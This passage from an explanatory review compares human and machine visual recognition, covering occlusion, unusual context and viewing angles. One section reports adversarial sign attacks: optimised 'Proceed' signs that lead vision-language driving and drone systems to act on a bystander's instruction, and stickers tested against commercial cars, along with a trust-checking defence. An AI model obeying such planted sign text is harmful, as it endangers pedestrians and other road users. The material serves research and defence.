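Averaged over both rounds, the original and faintly altered signs both scored 6.16, the visibly altered ones 6.15 and the scrambled ones 2.54. The pattern of scores did not differ significantly between rounds. Participants evidently understood that an AI system would struggle with a scrambled image, but they did not expect an adversarial pattern to affect the system.

Participants rated themselves highly, but this is weak evidence about how well people read such signs. Each statement named the correct sign, so participants only had to agree with it, and they had unlimited time. A driver has to identify the sign without being told its name, and while moving. Garcia and colleagues knew of no study that had measured whether people notice such alterations in realistic driving.

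Their finding that people overestimate AI also has a weakness. They compared the ratings with an expected AI accuracy of zero, taken from earlier work on the attacks, and did not report running a model on the 88 images. They also left "current AI technology" undefined to avoid influencing the answers. The participants clearly overestimated a classifier that a sticker was designed to defeat, but whether they overestimated the sign reader in a car depends on how well such stickers fool it.

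### Signs that give orders

A vision-language model can also fail on a sign that it reads correctly. If someone by the road holds up a "Proceed" sign, the model may act on it even though that person has no authority over traffic.

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, created signs of this kind for systems that use vision-language models to make decisions. The signs' highest success rates were 81.8 percent on a driving system, 72.8 percent on a simulated drone looking for a place to land, 95.5 percent on a drone system that tracks objects, and at least 87 percent on a real robotic vehicle.

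To design these signs, a program searched for the wording, colour, font, size and position most likely to work across many images of a scene. When someone held up a plain sign reading "Go Onward" or "Proceed" while pedestrians were crossing, the driving system, which used GPT-4o, correctly decided to stop. After a slight change to the colours of the "Proceed" sign, it decided to go. Since the word was the same, some of the effect may come from how easily the model could read it or how much the sign stood out.

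A model can't avoid the problem by ignoring all writing, because some signs are meant to change what a driver does. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, give the example of "TURN RIGHT", which could direct a car around a roadblock or over a cliff. They tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on tasks in scenes with either a helpful or a misleading instruction, and checked whether each model's plan was closer to the user's request or to the sign's instruction.

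The models tended to make both kinds of mistake. They read text well but often did not use it in their decisions, even when it was a useful warning. Models that were better at identifying where things were in the scene did respond to signs, but they were more likely to follow misleading signs than helpful ones.

A person in the same place would read the same words but decide differently whose instructions to follow, so these errors are not evidence that people and models use different visual cues to recognise signs. Training a model to look at the right parts of a sign would not help. Chang and colleagues separated perception from decision-making and added a step that checks whether the sign is trustworthy. In their tests, this preserved more than 95 percent of the helpful instructions and cut the success rate of misleading ones to about 3 percent.

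### From a misread frame to a car

Adversarial signs can fool a car on sale to the public. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues, 2019) describes a test by researchers at Harman International, a maker of car electronics, who had no access to the car's software. They designed about 1,500 altered speed limit signs to fool their own classifier, then displayed them on a television in front of a different one. About 100 signs fooled the second classifier from more than 90 percent of the angles at which it could read the normal sign. The researchers picked a final set from these by hand, printed the signs at full size and drove the car past them at 30 to 70 km/h.

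About 40 percent of the printed signs fooled the car's sign reader on almost every lap, including some that made the system freeze for about a minute. The printed signs were complete replacements with grey blotches that resemble wear, so they provide little evidence about stickers. They had also already passed two rounds of selection, so the 40 percent figure can't be used to estimate how often an altered sign would fool a car.

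Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested stickers on four commercial car models from 2023 and 2024. They reproduced three published methods for making a car fail to report a sign, including a version of Eykholt's. Like Morgulis and colleagues, they could not inspect the cars' software, so they designed the stickers against two publicly available detectors. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limits. These five pairs of car and sign, with three methods and two detectors, gave 30 combinations.

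They drove past each sign three times at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a parking structure. The cars recognised every unaltered sign. In 28 of the 30 combinations the stickers had no effect, and in the other two they worked on all three passes. The stickers' overall success rate was 6.67 percent, against an average of 51.6 percent in the original papers, which had mostly tested their stickers on other research models.

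Both successes involved the stop sign on the same car. The stickers worked in 2 of 12 combinations for stop signs and none of 18 for speed limit signs, so the low average hides one car's serious weakness. The average also reflects how little the researchers knew about the cars. Someone with full access to a car's software, as Eykholt and colleagues had to their classifiers, might do much better. Still, the expectations of Garcia's participants look more reasonable for these cars than for research classifiers, since most of the stickers made no difference.

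Wang and colleagues suggest that part of the reason is sign memory. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, and hid the sign for up to a minute. Then they drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as if it were there, and forgot it only after passing the spot. A sticker that hides a sign from such a car must work at every moment when the car could otherwise have recognised it. If the chance of success at each of m moments is f1, f2 and so on, and the moments are independent, then:

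chance of hiding the sign = f1 × f2 × … × fm

If a sticker must work at all 20 moments and has an independent 90 percent chance at each, it succeeds about 12 percent of the time (0.9 to the power of 20). A test that scored each frame separately would give a success rate of 90 percent.

The number of chances a car gets to read a sign depends on the distance at which it can first read the sign, its speed, and how long it needs to store a reading. At 30 miles per hour, a car covers about 13 metres a second. If it can read a sign from 30 metres away and store the reading in a tenth of a second, it gets about 22 chances. If it needs one second, it gets about two, and the same sticker would succeed about 80 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues found that one second was enough to store a reading but could not measure the minimum.

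The moments are also unlikely to be independent. Successive frames show almost the same view, so a sticker that hides the sign in one will probably hide it in the next. In the example with 20 moments, the true figure would then lie between 12 and 90 percent.

Wang and colleagues estimated the effect for the three published methods by printing stop signs with each pattern, filming them outdoors, and testing them with the detectors that each method had full access to. They measured how often the detectors missed the sign in each five-metre stretch of the approach, then applied the product formula for speeds of 25 to 35 miles per hour.

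| Method | Frames in which the sign was hidden, average | Same, in the weakest stretch | Estimated success against a car with sign memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 (a version of Eykholt's) | 56.8% | 10.0% | 6.6% |
| 2019 | 87.1% | 56.6% | 45.1% |
| 2022 | 47.5% | 3.1% | 5.2% |

The 2018 stickers hid the sign from the detector almost completely beyond 20 metres, but between 5 and 10 metres the detector found it in nine out of ten frames. Detection at that closer range is enough for a car that remembers the signs it has detected.

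Memory can't fully explain why the cars resisted the stickers. None of the six sticker designs fooled the only car without memory, and the car that was fooled did have it. The two stickers that fooled that car must have hidden the stop sign from it for nearly the whole approach.

Eykholt's original stickers cause a stop sign to be misread as a different sign rather than hiding it. Wang and colleagues did not test such stickers on cars, but they point out that the result would depend on whether a later reading replaces a stored one. If the first reading stays, the view from far away determines the result, but if later readings replace it, the reading of a speed limit sign would depend on the view from close up. Eykholt and colleagues expected a car to take a majority vote over several frames, in which case errors in 84.8 percent of frames would probably decide the vote. The same video could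 therefore lead to different results in different cars.

A model's misreading of a single frame is good evidence of a weakness in that model, but a wrong answer throughout the car's approach to the sign is much stronger evidence of a weakness in the car. However, Wang and colleagues recorded only which sign the car displayed to its driver, and did not test whether any car would have failed to brake.

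Counting the frames in which an attack works can also make a car look safer than it is. A pattern meant to make a car detect a sign that isn't there needs to work only once, because the car then keeps the false sign in memory. With a 10 percent chance at each of 20 independent moments, the pattern would work at least once about 88 percent of the time. The 2019 method in the table has a version that creates false signs. It fooled the detector in about a third as many frames as the version that hides signs, but its estimated success rate against a car with sign memory was 87.6 percent, almost twice that of the hiding version.

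## Partly hidden objects and signs

A branch in front of a speed limit sign can hide the same digit that a sticker would. When something in front of an object hides part of it, researchers call this occlusion and the thing in front the occluder.

People and models can do three different tasks with a partly hidden object: name it, infer its hidden shape, and notice that something is covering it. Suppose leaves cover the left half of a stop sign. The letters "OP" on a red background can be enough to name the sign, because they rule out the alternatives. Inferring its hidden shape, which psychologists call amodal completion, means working out that the outline continues behind the leaves and has eight corners. Noticing the occlusion means recognising that the sign doesn't end where the leaves begin. A classifier outputs only a name, so it can succeed without doing the other two tasks. A high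 score for naming partly hidden objects is therefore weak evidence that a model can infer their shape, and a low score for inferring shape is weak evidence that it can't name them.

Occluders make objects harder to name because they remove evidence and add edges, colours and textures that belong to something else. *Robustness of Object Recognition under Extreme Occlusion in Humans and Computational Models* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a cat in front of the object to be named. The parts of a network that respond to fur will respond to the cat and distort the answer, whereas a plain patch would cause fewer misleading responses.

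Suppose a classifier with only two categories gives an unobstructed car a score of 5 for "car" and 1 for "cat". If a grey patch over half the car lowers the car score to 3, the classifier still gives "car" a probability of 88 percent. If a cat covers the same half instead, the car score also falls to 3, but the cat score rises to 4, so the classifier answers "cat" with a probability of 73 percent.

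### Time to fill in what is missing

In *Recurrent computations for visual pattern completion*, Tang, Schrimpf and colleagues (2017) mostly tested how losing visual evidence affects recognition. They took pictures of 325 objects in five categories (animals, chairs, faces, fruits and vehicles) and made 40 versions of each that showed only a few randomly placed parts. Twenty-one people saw images for 25 to 150 milliseconds and chose a category. They were right 80 percent of the time when about 35 percent of an object was visible, and 59 percent of the time when about 10 percent was visible. Guessing would be right 20 percent of the time.

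People did better when a black surface visibly covered parts of an object than when those parts were absent. A covering surface can evidently help people as well as hinder them, perhaps because it shows that the rest of the object is still there.

In some trials, a mask of visual noise followed the image. The mask reduced accuracy for whole objects only at the shortest exposures, but it reduced accuracy severely for partial objects at exposures of up to 100 milliseconds. Tang and colleagues attribute the difference to recurrent processing, in which signals loop back to the same stage of the visual system or an earlier one. The first pass through the system identifies most whole objects before the mask can interfere. Partial objects seem to need the slower loops, which the mask interrupts.

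Recordings from electrodes in the brains of epilepsy patients fit this account. Signals that distinguished one category from another arrived about 50 milliseconds later for partial objects than for whole ones. Masking also tended to impair recognition more for images with longer delays, although the correlation was weak (0.37) and the delays and masking effects were measured in different people. *Neuroimaging Findings on Amodal Completion*, a review, describes a delay of 55 milliseconds for occluded objects in another experiment.

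Delays alone can't show that the loops fill in what is hidden, but *Recurrent pattern completion drives the neocortical representation of sensory inference* provides more direct evidence from mice. The researchers found cells in the first visual area of the cortex that respond to illusory contours, edges that the brain infers where the image has none. When they stimulated these cells with light, the surrounding network produced the activity that normally accompanies such a contour, even though the mouse had nothing to look at. However, an illusory contour is much simpler to infer than the hidden back half of a car.

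Tang and colleagues compared people with networks that had no loops, mainly AlexNet, an early convolutional network. They trained a simple classifier on AlexNet's responses to whole objects and tested it on partial ones. It was about as accurate as people on whole objects but significantly less accurate when less than 40 percent of the object was visible. Four newer convolutional networks, including ResNet-50, also did worse than people.

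They then added loops to AlexNet's last layer before the answer, in the form of a Hopfield network. Every unit in a Hopfield network connects to every other, and the weights of the connections store whole patterns. In the simplest version, each unit is either +1 or −1. The weight between two units is +1 if they have the same value in the stored pattern and −1 if they differ. At each step, every unit multiplies the other units' values by the weights, adds up the results and takes the sign of the total:

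new value of unit i = sign of the sum of (weight between i and j × value of j), over all other units j

Suppose the stored pattern is (+1, +1, −1, −1), but part of the object is missing and the network starts from (+1, −1, −1, −1). The second unit receives 1 × 1 from the first unit and −1 × −1 from each of the third and fourth. The total is 3, so the second unit switches to +1. The other three keep their values, and the network has restored the whole pattern.

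The layer had 4,096 units, and the stored patterns came only from whole objects. The loops raised accuracy on partial objects to 57 percent, a significant improvement on AlexNet alone, and the model's pattern of correct answers became more like people's. A mask affected the model and people in similar ways. The model's accuracy was 37 percent when the researchers fed in the mask after two steps and 58 percent when they waited 256 steps.

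These results suggest a cause of errors other than a strategy difference as defined here. A person and a network may rely on the same visible wheel and window, but the person's brain has time to process that evidence repeatedly, while the network processes it only once. Tang and colleagues point out that a fixed number of loops is equivalent to a longer series of layers, so a deep enough network could in principle do the same processing without loops.

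Processing time also affects whether a comparison is fair. *Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions* reviews experiments that used magnetic pulses to briefly disrupt parts of the brain. Their results suggest that recurrent processing begins within about 100 milliseconds, so the 200-millisecond exposures in the tests of distorted images probably gave people time for some recurrent processing, even with a mask.

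Training is another possible cause, since the networks learned the categories only from whole objects, while people have seen partly hidden animals and chairs all their lives. Tang and colleagues addressed this with invented shapes, which people could still sort when little of each was visible. So people don't need to have seen a particular kind of object partly hidden to recognize it, but long experience with occlusion in general may still help them.

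### From blank patches to real occluders

Zhu and colleagues used occluders that hide part of the object and also add misleading evidence. Each of their 500 test images shows a vehicle behind two to four unrelated objects, such as animals or furniture, pasted in by computer. In 77 percent of the images, these objects hide 60 to 80 percent of the vehicle. The models again learned only from images of unobstructed vehicles. The table gives the percentage of vehicles named correctly.

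| | Nothing in front | Heavy occlusion |
|---|---|---|
| People | not tested | 93.3 |
| AlexNet | 89.8 | 50.0 |
| ResNet-18 | 90.1 | 54.0 |
| VGG16 | 94.7 | 62.6 |
| AlexNet with a Hopfield network | 77.7 | 46.0 |
| Model that combines parts | 92.9 | 67.0 |
| Same model, ignoring where the parts are | 89.9 | 58.9 |

The 31-point difference between people and VGG16, the best standard network, is uncertain because of how the people were tested and scored. The 25 participants had unlimited time, and a red box showed them which object to name, but they typed names freely without knowing that there were only five categories. Zhu and colleagues excluded 5,359 of the 25,000 answers because they fitted none of the categories or more than one. If all of those answers were wrong, human accuracy would be about 73 percent, and the gap would be about 10 points.

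The Hopfield network raised accuracy on objects behind plain masks from 40.9 to 46.8 percent, much as in the earlier study, but accuracy on vehicles behind real objects was slightly higher without it, at 48.6 percent. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a plain mask mainly silences some of the network's units, while a real object also activates the wrong ones, which makes the stored pattern harder to recover. They add that the network may have been too small for their more varied images, since a Hopfield network can store only about 0.15 patterns per unit.

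The model that combines parts did better because it looks for parts such as wheels and licence plates, then checks whether they are in plausible positions for a bus or a car. When the researchers made it ignore the positions, accuracy fell by three points on unobstructed vehicles and by eight on hidden ones. Both versions had learned from the same labelled parts, so extra labels can't explain the difference. This is the kind of experiment needed to test the second premise, and the result supports the premise for only part of the gap, since even the full model remained well below 93 percent.

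Newer vision transformers can lose much more of an image than these older networks before they fail. *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021) describes a test in which researchers divided each image into a grid of 196 patches and blacked out a random selection. With half of each image gone, a transformer called DeiT-S still classified 70 percent of the images correctly. ResNet-50, a convolutional network of about the same size, classified 0.1 percent correctly, which is no better than guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 categories.

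The two models differ so widely that it is hard to generalise about how machines handle occlusion. But the test may also favour transformers, because they process an image in patches and the black squares lined up exactly with those patches, leaving each one either intact or blank. A convolutional network processes the image across patch borders, where the squares would have created many artificial edges.

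Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition*, took images from videos in which one thing really passes in front of another, instead of adding artificial patches. They sorted the 88,000 images, which cover 23 categories, by whether nothing, up to half, or more than half of the object was hidden. Twenty people classified a selection of the test images by answering narrowing questions, such as whether the image contained an animal, so that they didn't have to remember all 23 categories.

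Kassaw and colleagues object that the study by Zhu and colleagues used only vehicles, unrealistic scenes and outdated networks. They also argue that the gap should measure whether a model's accuracy falls further than it has to. Any observer does worse when there is less to see, so a fall in accuracy alone doesn't show that the model is at fault. Human accuracy gives an estimate of how much information is still there.

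By that standard, the transformers did well. They were more accurate than the convolutional networks and only modestly less accurate than people. But models, especially those built on convolutional networks, were still much less accurate than people when the object showed through many small openings, as it does behind a fence or leaves. The researchers call this diffuse occlusion. A fence may be so disruptive because it splits an object into small pieces and adds edges throughout, while a suitcase can hide just as much of a cat but leave its head in one piece. Leaves in front of a road sign are also diffuse occluders, although Kassaw and colleagues did not test road signs.

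### The colour of the occluder

The occluders that most reduce accuracy can differ between people and some networks. In *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion*, King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026) drew stripes across 80 photographs, always in the same places. The stripes were black, a colour from the object, or a colour from the surrounding scene. A brown stripe on a brown bird removes as much of the bird as a black one, so any difference in accuracy must come from the stripe's colour.

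Human participants did a matching task. They saw an image with or without stripes for 150 milliseconds, then a mask, then an image without stripes, and had to decide whether both images showed the same kind of object. The 165 people in the final analysis were right 93.0 percent of the time when neither image had stripes, 87.4 percent with black stripes, 87.1 percent with stripes in object colours and 85.5 percent with stripes in scene colours.

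King and colleagues conclude that colours from the context impair people more than neutral ones. Their statistics support this only for scene colours, which lowered people's scores by about two points compared with black. The difference between object colours and black was well within what chance could produce.

The older convolutional networks showed the opposite pattern, doing worst with black stripes and best with scene colours, whether the stripes were horizontal, vertical or diagonal. Even with scene colours, a striped picture is not easier than a clear one. Two of the three transformers, ViT and MaxViT, did worst with scene colours, as people did, though the effects were small. The third, Swin, behaved more like the convolutional networks.

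People had two choices and the models had 1,000, so subtracting their percentages doesn't give a reliability gap. The directions of the effects can still be compared, and they are good evidence that people and the older networks use different strategies. If both handled a stripe the same way, the same change of colour should not help one and harm the other. People may recognise black stripes more easily as something in front of the object, which would fit the benefit Tang and colleagues found from a visible black surface. The networks may instead process the stripes' sharp edges as part of the picture.

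The sample size limits how much this can explain, because a few unusual photographs among the 80 could affect the ranking of colours. The choice of network also mattered more than the colour in at least one comparison. ResNet-101, a convolutional network, classified only 18 of the 80 objects correctly in every condition, while ViT-B/16, a transformer, classified 71.

Training also changed the effect of colour. King and colleagues trained three copies of a small ResNet, one on ordinary pictures, one on pictures with black patches, and one on pictures with patches in colours taken from the image. On test pictures with coloured patches, their accuracy was 61.6, 62.3 and 65.7 percent respectively. Some of the original weakness therefore came from the lack of such patches in training. However, the test patches were much like those used to train the third copy, so the gain may not carry over to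 objects behind fences and leaves.

### Noticing that something is hidden

Vision-language models can answer questions about hidden shape directly. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) created a test of this, O-Bench, in *Beyond the Visible*. It has 4,588 multiple-choice questions about 1,365 images. They started from photographs of unobstructed objects and added a computer-generated object that might or might not cover part of the target, so they knew exactly what was hidden.

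Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate of the 22 models tested, averaging 62.2 percent over five tasks. People averaged 89.6 percent, and guessing would average 35 percent.

| Task | Guessing | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether one named object partly covers another | 50 | 84.5 | 97.0 | 12.5 |
| Say whether an object is partly hidden | 50 | 76.7 | 96.7 | 20.0 |
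| Choose the right description of the whole object | 25 | 66.3 | 91.3 | 25.0 |
| Reason from the whole object, for example to count a truck's tyres | 25 | 51.1 | 84.0 | 32.9 |
| Estimate what percentage is hidden | 25 | 32.5 | 79.0 | 46.5 |

No task in O-Bench requires a model to name a hidden object. A typical question is "Is the bottle partially occluded?", which already names the object, and Liu and colleagues removed images in which the target was too well hidden to recognise. A model could therefore do badly on O-Bench and still be able to name every object in it. The largest gap is on estimating a percentage to within five points, which a driver doesn't need to do to recognise a sign.

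The errors in noticing occlusion at all matter more. Many models scored close to 50 percent, and most of the open-source models missed more than half of the real occlusions. They consistently tended to treat the visible part as the complete object unless the evidence against this was very clear. If a model in a car did the same with a pedestrian partly hidden behind a parked van, it might identify the pedestrian correctly but misjudge how far the person's body extended into the road.

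Liu and colleagues argue that neither larger models nor longer reasoning is enough to close the gap. The largest InternVL3 model, with 78 billion parameters, scored 51.0 percent, slightly below the 38-billion version's 51.2. The 72-billion Qwen2.5-VL model also did slightly worse than the 32-billion one. Reasoning at length before answering raised scores by about five points for each of the three models tested this way, a small gain compared with the 27-point gap.

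These comparisons show that two families of models stopped improving with size, but they don't rule out that size can help. The 38-billion version of InternVL3 scored five points higher than the 14-billion version, and the part that processes images was also larger, with 6 billion weights instead of 300 million. Liu and colleagues suspect that this part limits performance. If they are right, improving it could make a model considerably better without changing how the model reasons.

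The human score comes from three volunteers, who each answered a different set of 500 questions. Their lead over the models is too large to be due to which questions they got, but three people are too few to show how much human ability varies. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't cover the leading models of late 2026.

### Hidden road signs

A car needs to recognise a partly hidden stop sign early enough to stop. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, built this requirement into a test at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They calculated the stopping distance in metres from the speed s in kilometres per hour, the reaction time r in seconds and the friction f between tyres and road:

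stopping distance = (s × r) / 3.6 + s² / (250 × f)

The researchers ran five detectors on the same camera images and averaged the detectors' probabilities for "stop sign". To pass, the average had to reach 0.75 before the car came within its stopping distance, and then stay at or above that level. At 30 miles per hour (about 48 km/h), with a reaction time of one second and a friction coefficient of 0.75 for dry asphalt, the car travels about 13 metres before it brakes and 12 more before it stops.

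Most of the test took place in a driving simulator, with about 2,000 combinations of weather, light and obstacles. In clear weather, the detectors passed easily when nothing blocked the sign, but when a parked ambulance partly blocked it, the average was still close to zero at the stopping distance of about 26 metres. It reached 0.75 only at about 14 metres, too late for a comfortable stop.

The pass mark is strict because one detector's miss can make the whole group fail. If four detectors give the sign a probability of 0.9 and the fifth misses it, the average is 0.72 and the group fails, although a car with any of the other four would have found the sign. An average close to zero, however, means that practically all of the detectors missed it.

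The researchers also drove a real car towards a stop sign with a person standing in front of it. At 25 miles per hour, the average was near zero at the stopping distance of 19 metres and did not pass 0.75 until about 13 metres. At 10 miles per hour, it was above 0.75 between about 28 and 12 metres, fell to about 0.15 at 10 metres, and recovered at about 7 metres, just before the stopping distance of 6 metres.

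Vassilev and colleagues classify both runs as unsafe because a sudden loss of confidence could make a car stop braking. The slow run would probably have been harmless in a car with sign memory. The detectors recognised the sign for about 16 metres, which takes more than three seconds at that speed, and the cars with memory that Wang and colleagues tested needed at most one second of detection to remember a sign. Memory would not have helped in the faster run, because the detectors found the sign too late. It is unclear why they found it from 28 metres in one run and not in the other. The person may have hidden more of the sign, or the greater speed may have blurred the image.

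The five detectors were general-purpose models trained on everyday photographs, not any car's software. The test shows that an obstacle can delay detection dangerously, but it had no human participants, so it does not measure a reliability gap. From 26 metres away, the ambulance may have hidden so much of the sign that a driver would have missed it too. To find out, researchers would need to show people the same camera images in the same order and record the distance at which they first recognise the sign.

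## Familiar objects in unusual places and positions

An object in full view can still be hard to name when its surroundings or position are unusual, as with a cow on a beach, an elephant in a living room, or a school bus on its side. These changes affect the image in different ways. Changing the background or adding another unexpected object leaves the original object's pixels the same, unless the added object covers part of it. An unusual viewing angle changes those pixels but may not affect the surroundings. A model could therefore handle one of these changes and fail on another.

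### New backgrounds

Camera traps are cameras that biologists leave outdoors, where heat or movement triggers them. Each one stays in place, so its background hardly changes. A model trained on such pictures may learn the background along with the animal. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, tested for this with 57,868 images from 20 cameras in the American Southwest. They trained an Inception-v3 classifier on pictures from ten locations, then tested it on pictures from the same locations on other days and from nine new locations. The 15 animal categories stayed the same.

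The classifier got 19 percent of the animals wrong at familiar locations and 41 percent at new ones. When the researchers cropped each picture to a box around the animal, the error rates fell to 8 and 20 percent. Removing most of the background nearly halved the gap, from 22 to 12 percentage points, but the error rate at new locations was still more than double the rate at familiar ones. Some of the remaining difference may come from lighting and the type of camera, which also varied between locations. Quadrupling the number of training images per location raised accuracy on cropped animals at new locations by only about three percentage points.

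The ability to find animals carried over to new places better than the ability to name them. On a scale from 0 to 100 that combines missed animals and false alarms, a detector scored about 77 at familiar locations and 71 at new ones. When it could use the most confident detection from each short burst of pictures, it scored about 85 at both kinds of location. In *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) proposed making use of this kind of strength by running a general animal detector everywhere and training a new classifier for each region on a smaller set of labelled images.

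The 2018 experiment shows a model failure, but it has no human baseline. The biologists who supplied the correct labels could look through a whole burst of pictures when one was unclear, and the researchers say they do not know how well a person would do on single frames. *WildIng* (2026) combines the experiment's images with pictures from the African savanna to test how well models perform when the region changes.

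### Unexpected companions

Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, cut an elephant out of one photograph and pasted it at many positions in a picture of a living room. At some positions, a leading detector of the time missed the elephant or labeled it a chair. Adding the elephant also made the detector miss a cup and a book it had found before, and relabel a chair as a couch.

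The researchers then slid pasted objects across 29 images in steps of five pixels and checked whether the detector still found the original objects. By a fairly loose standard, the pasted object disturbed the other detections at 20.6 percent of positions. When they left out positions where the pasted object covered any part of another object, the figure was 4.5 percent. Occlusion therefore explains much, but not all, of the effect.

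Some of the remaining errors arise because a detector uses pixels that don't belong to the object. It classifies the object from a rectangular region that also contains background, and pixels outside the rectangle can affect the result too. In one picture, a detector labelled a partly visible cat as a zebra. The label stayed the same when the researchers blanked everything outside the box around the cat, but changed to "cat" when they also blanked the non-cat pixels inside the box. When they then filled the area outside the box with noise, the label changed to "dog".

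Pasting an object into a picture may also change a detector's prediction for an object far from the pasted one, for a reason unrelated to context. Detectors usually propose several overlapping boxes and keep only the most confident. If the pasted object hides the object in that box, a box that would have been discarded can survive, and this can set off further changes elsewhere. Copying an object to another spot in its own picture also caused errors, so errors don't require an unfamiliar combination of objects. Pasting also leaves abrupt edges that ordinary photographs lack.

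Rosenfeld and colleagues did not test people on these pictures. They cite earlier work showing that people can recognise objects out of context but need more time. That work gives a reason to expect a human advantage but does not measure one.

### When the setting is good evidence

Using an object's surroundings is not a mistake in itself. Bayes' rule shows how an observer should combine them with the object's appearance. The observer starts with a prior, the probability of each object in that setting, and multiplies it by the probability that such an object would look like this. For a patch that must be either a boat or a car:

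probability of boat = (prior for boat × chance that a boat looks like this) / (the same product for boat + the same product for car)

Suppose a distant object appears as a small white patch. Boats look like this 20 percent of the time and cars 30 percent, so the patch alone is slightly better evidence for a car. Suppose also that 99 of every 100 such objects on water are boats, and 99 of every 100 on roads are cars.

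- On water, the probability of a boat is (0.99 × 0.2) / (0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.3), or 98.5 percent.
- On a road, the probability of a car is (0.99 × 0.3) / (0.99 × 0.3 + 0.01 × 0.2), or 99.3 percent.

The pixels of the patch are identical, but the best answer differs, and an observer who ignored the setting would do much worse.

Now suppose a flood has carried a car into a river. The camera is closer this time, and the shape it records is 20 times as likely to come from a car as from a boat. If cars and boats were equally likely beforehand, the probability of a car would be 95 percent. But on water the prior odds of a car versus a boat are 1 to 99, so the final odds are 20 to 99, and the probability of a car is only 17 percent. The observer answers "boat" and is wrong. The observer would answer "car" only if the shape were more than 99 times as likely to come from a car as from a boat.

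This error comes from a rule that is usually right, and a person with the same evidence and experience would make it too. The rule becomes a shortcut when a model keeps using it where it no longer holds. If half the objects on the water in a flooded town are cars, the prior odds are even and the same view should make a car 95 percent probable. A model that learned its prior from holiday photographs will still label the car a boat. It would also be a shortcut to rely on the water so heavily that even a clear view of a car makes no difference. *Analysing object detectors from the perspective of co-occurring object categories* (2018) describes a way to look for such reliance by painting the objects of one category grey and seeing how much detectors can still infer from the surroundings.

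### People in the wrong setting

If people combine evidence in roughly this way, a normal setting should help them most when an object is hard to make out, and a wrong one should mislead them. Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman (2019) found both effects in *Putting visual object recognition in context*. In each online experiment, 80 people saw a box marking where the object would appear, then saw the picture for 200 milliseconds and typed any word they liked to name the object. Showing the full scene instead of a crop containing only the object multiplied accuracy by 4.7 for the smallest objects but by only 1.1 for the largest. When the researchers pasted objects into unsuitable scenes, people were less accurate than with the crop alone.

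*When Pigs Fly* (Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compares these human results with those of several models. Two of these, CATNet from the earlier study and the paper's own CRTNet, process the object and the scene separately before combining them. DenseNet receives only a crop around the object. The table gives the percentage of objects named correctly. Small objects measure 16 to 32 pixels and medium ones 112 to 144.

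| | Small, original scene | Small, wrong scene | Medium, original scene | Medium, object alone | Medium, wrong scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 56.0 | 5.9 | 78.9 | 62.0 | 38.8 |
| CRTNet | 50.2 | 10.6 | 91.5 | 76.6 | 51.1 |
| CATNet | 37.5 | 3.6 | 72.8 | 38.9 | 24.5 |
| DenseNet | 13.1 | 11.2 | 67.1 | 67.1 | 55.4 |

DenseNet did best with objects in the wrong scenes because it used so little of the surrounding scene, but for the same reason it recognized hardly any small objects in their original scenes. People evidently don't ignore the setting to avoid being misled by it.

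CRTNet identified objects in the wrong scenes more accurately than people did at every object size. This doesn't show that it recognizes objects more reliably, because it chose from 55 labels while people had to produce a word that matched other people's answers. Comparing how much accuracy each lost is fairer. For medium objects, people's accuracy was 23 percentage points lower in a wrong scene than with the object alone, and CRTNet's was 25.5 points lower. So these pictures don't show that machines are especially weak at handling unusual context.

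CRTNet limits the damage by estimating how far it can trust the object's appearance. It makes one prediction from the object alone and another from the object and scene together, then averages them:

final probability = p × (object alone) + (1 − p) × (object and scene)

Here p is the model's confidence in the first prediction. For the car in the river, the probability of "car" might be 95 percent in the first prediction and 17 percent in the second. If p is 0.9, the final probability is 87 percent, and the model identifies the car correctly. This method offers some protection when the prior is wrong, though it would be a poor method if the prior were always accurate.

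Bomatter and colleagues also built computer-generated rooms in which they could make a mug float, put a microwave in a bathroom, or enlarge an object to as much as four times its normal size. People were less accurate in all these situations, even with enlarged objects, which are normally easier to recognise. This time people were more accurate than CRTNet, especially on small objects, even though they had to name the objects freely. However, CRTNet was trained on photographs, so some of its errors may come from the switch to computer graphics rather than the odd contexts.

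CRTNet's accuracy across the 12 conditions had a correlation of 0.89 with people's, which the researchers take as a sign that it behaves like people. But a version of CRTNet that used only the object had the same correlation, so this is weak evidence that the model uses context as people do. The conditions combined six kinds of context with two object sizes, and size alone could produce much of the correlation.

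### Unusual angles

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) tested the effect of viewing angle using 3D computer models of 30 traffic-related objects, such as a school bus and a traffic light. They placed the objects against a plain background, which rules out any effect of the setting. Inception-v3 correctly named 83 percent of the images in ordinary views, but its median accuracy across the objects fell to about 3 percent in random poses.

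That figure exaggerates the effect of rotation, because the objects' positions and distances were also random. Many of the objects must have looked very small, and the network's correct answers came mostly from images in which the object was close. The researchers isolated rotation in another test, which started from poses in which the network had recognised the object. Turning an object by 8 to 10 degrees in an unlucky direction was typically enough to cause an error.

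Alcorn and colleagues also trained AlexNet on random poses of the 30 objects. Its error rate on those objects fell from 99.7 to 6.7 percent, but on seven other objects from the same categories it was still 89.2 percent. The network had apparently learned how particular objects look from many sides, which did little to help it recognise other buses or traffic lights. They describe many of the misread images as recognisable to humans, but their main experiments tested only models and so provide no human baseline for comparison.

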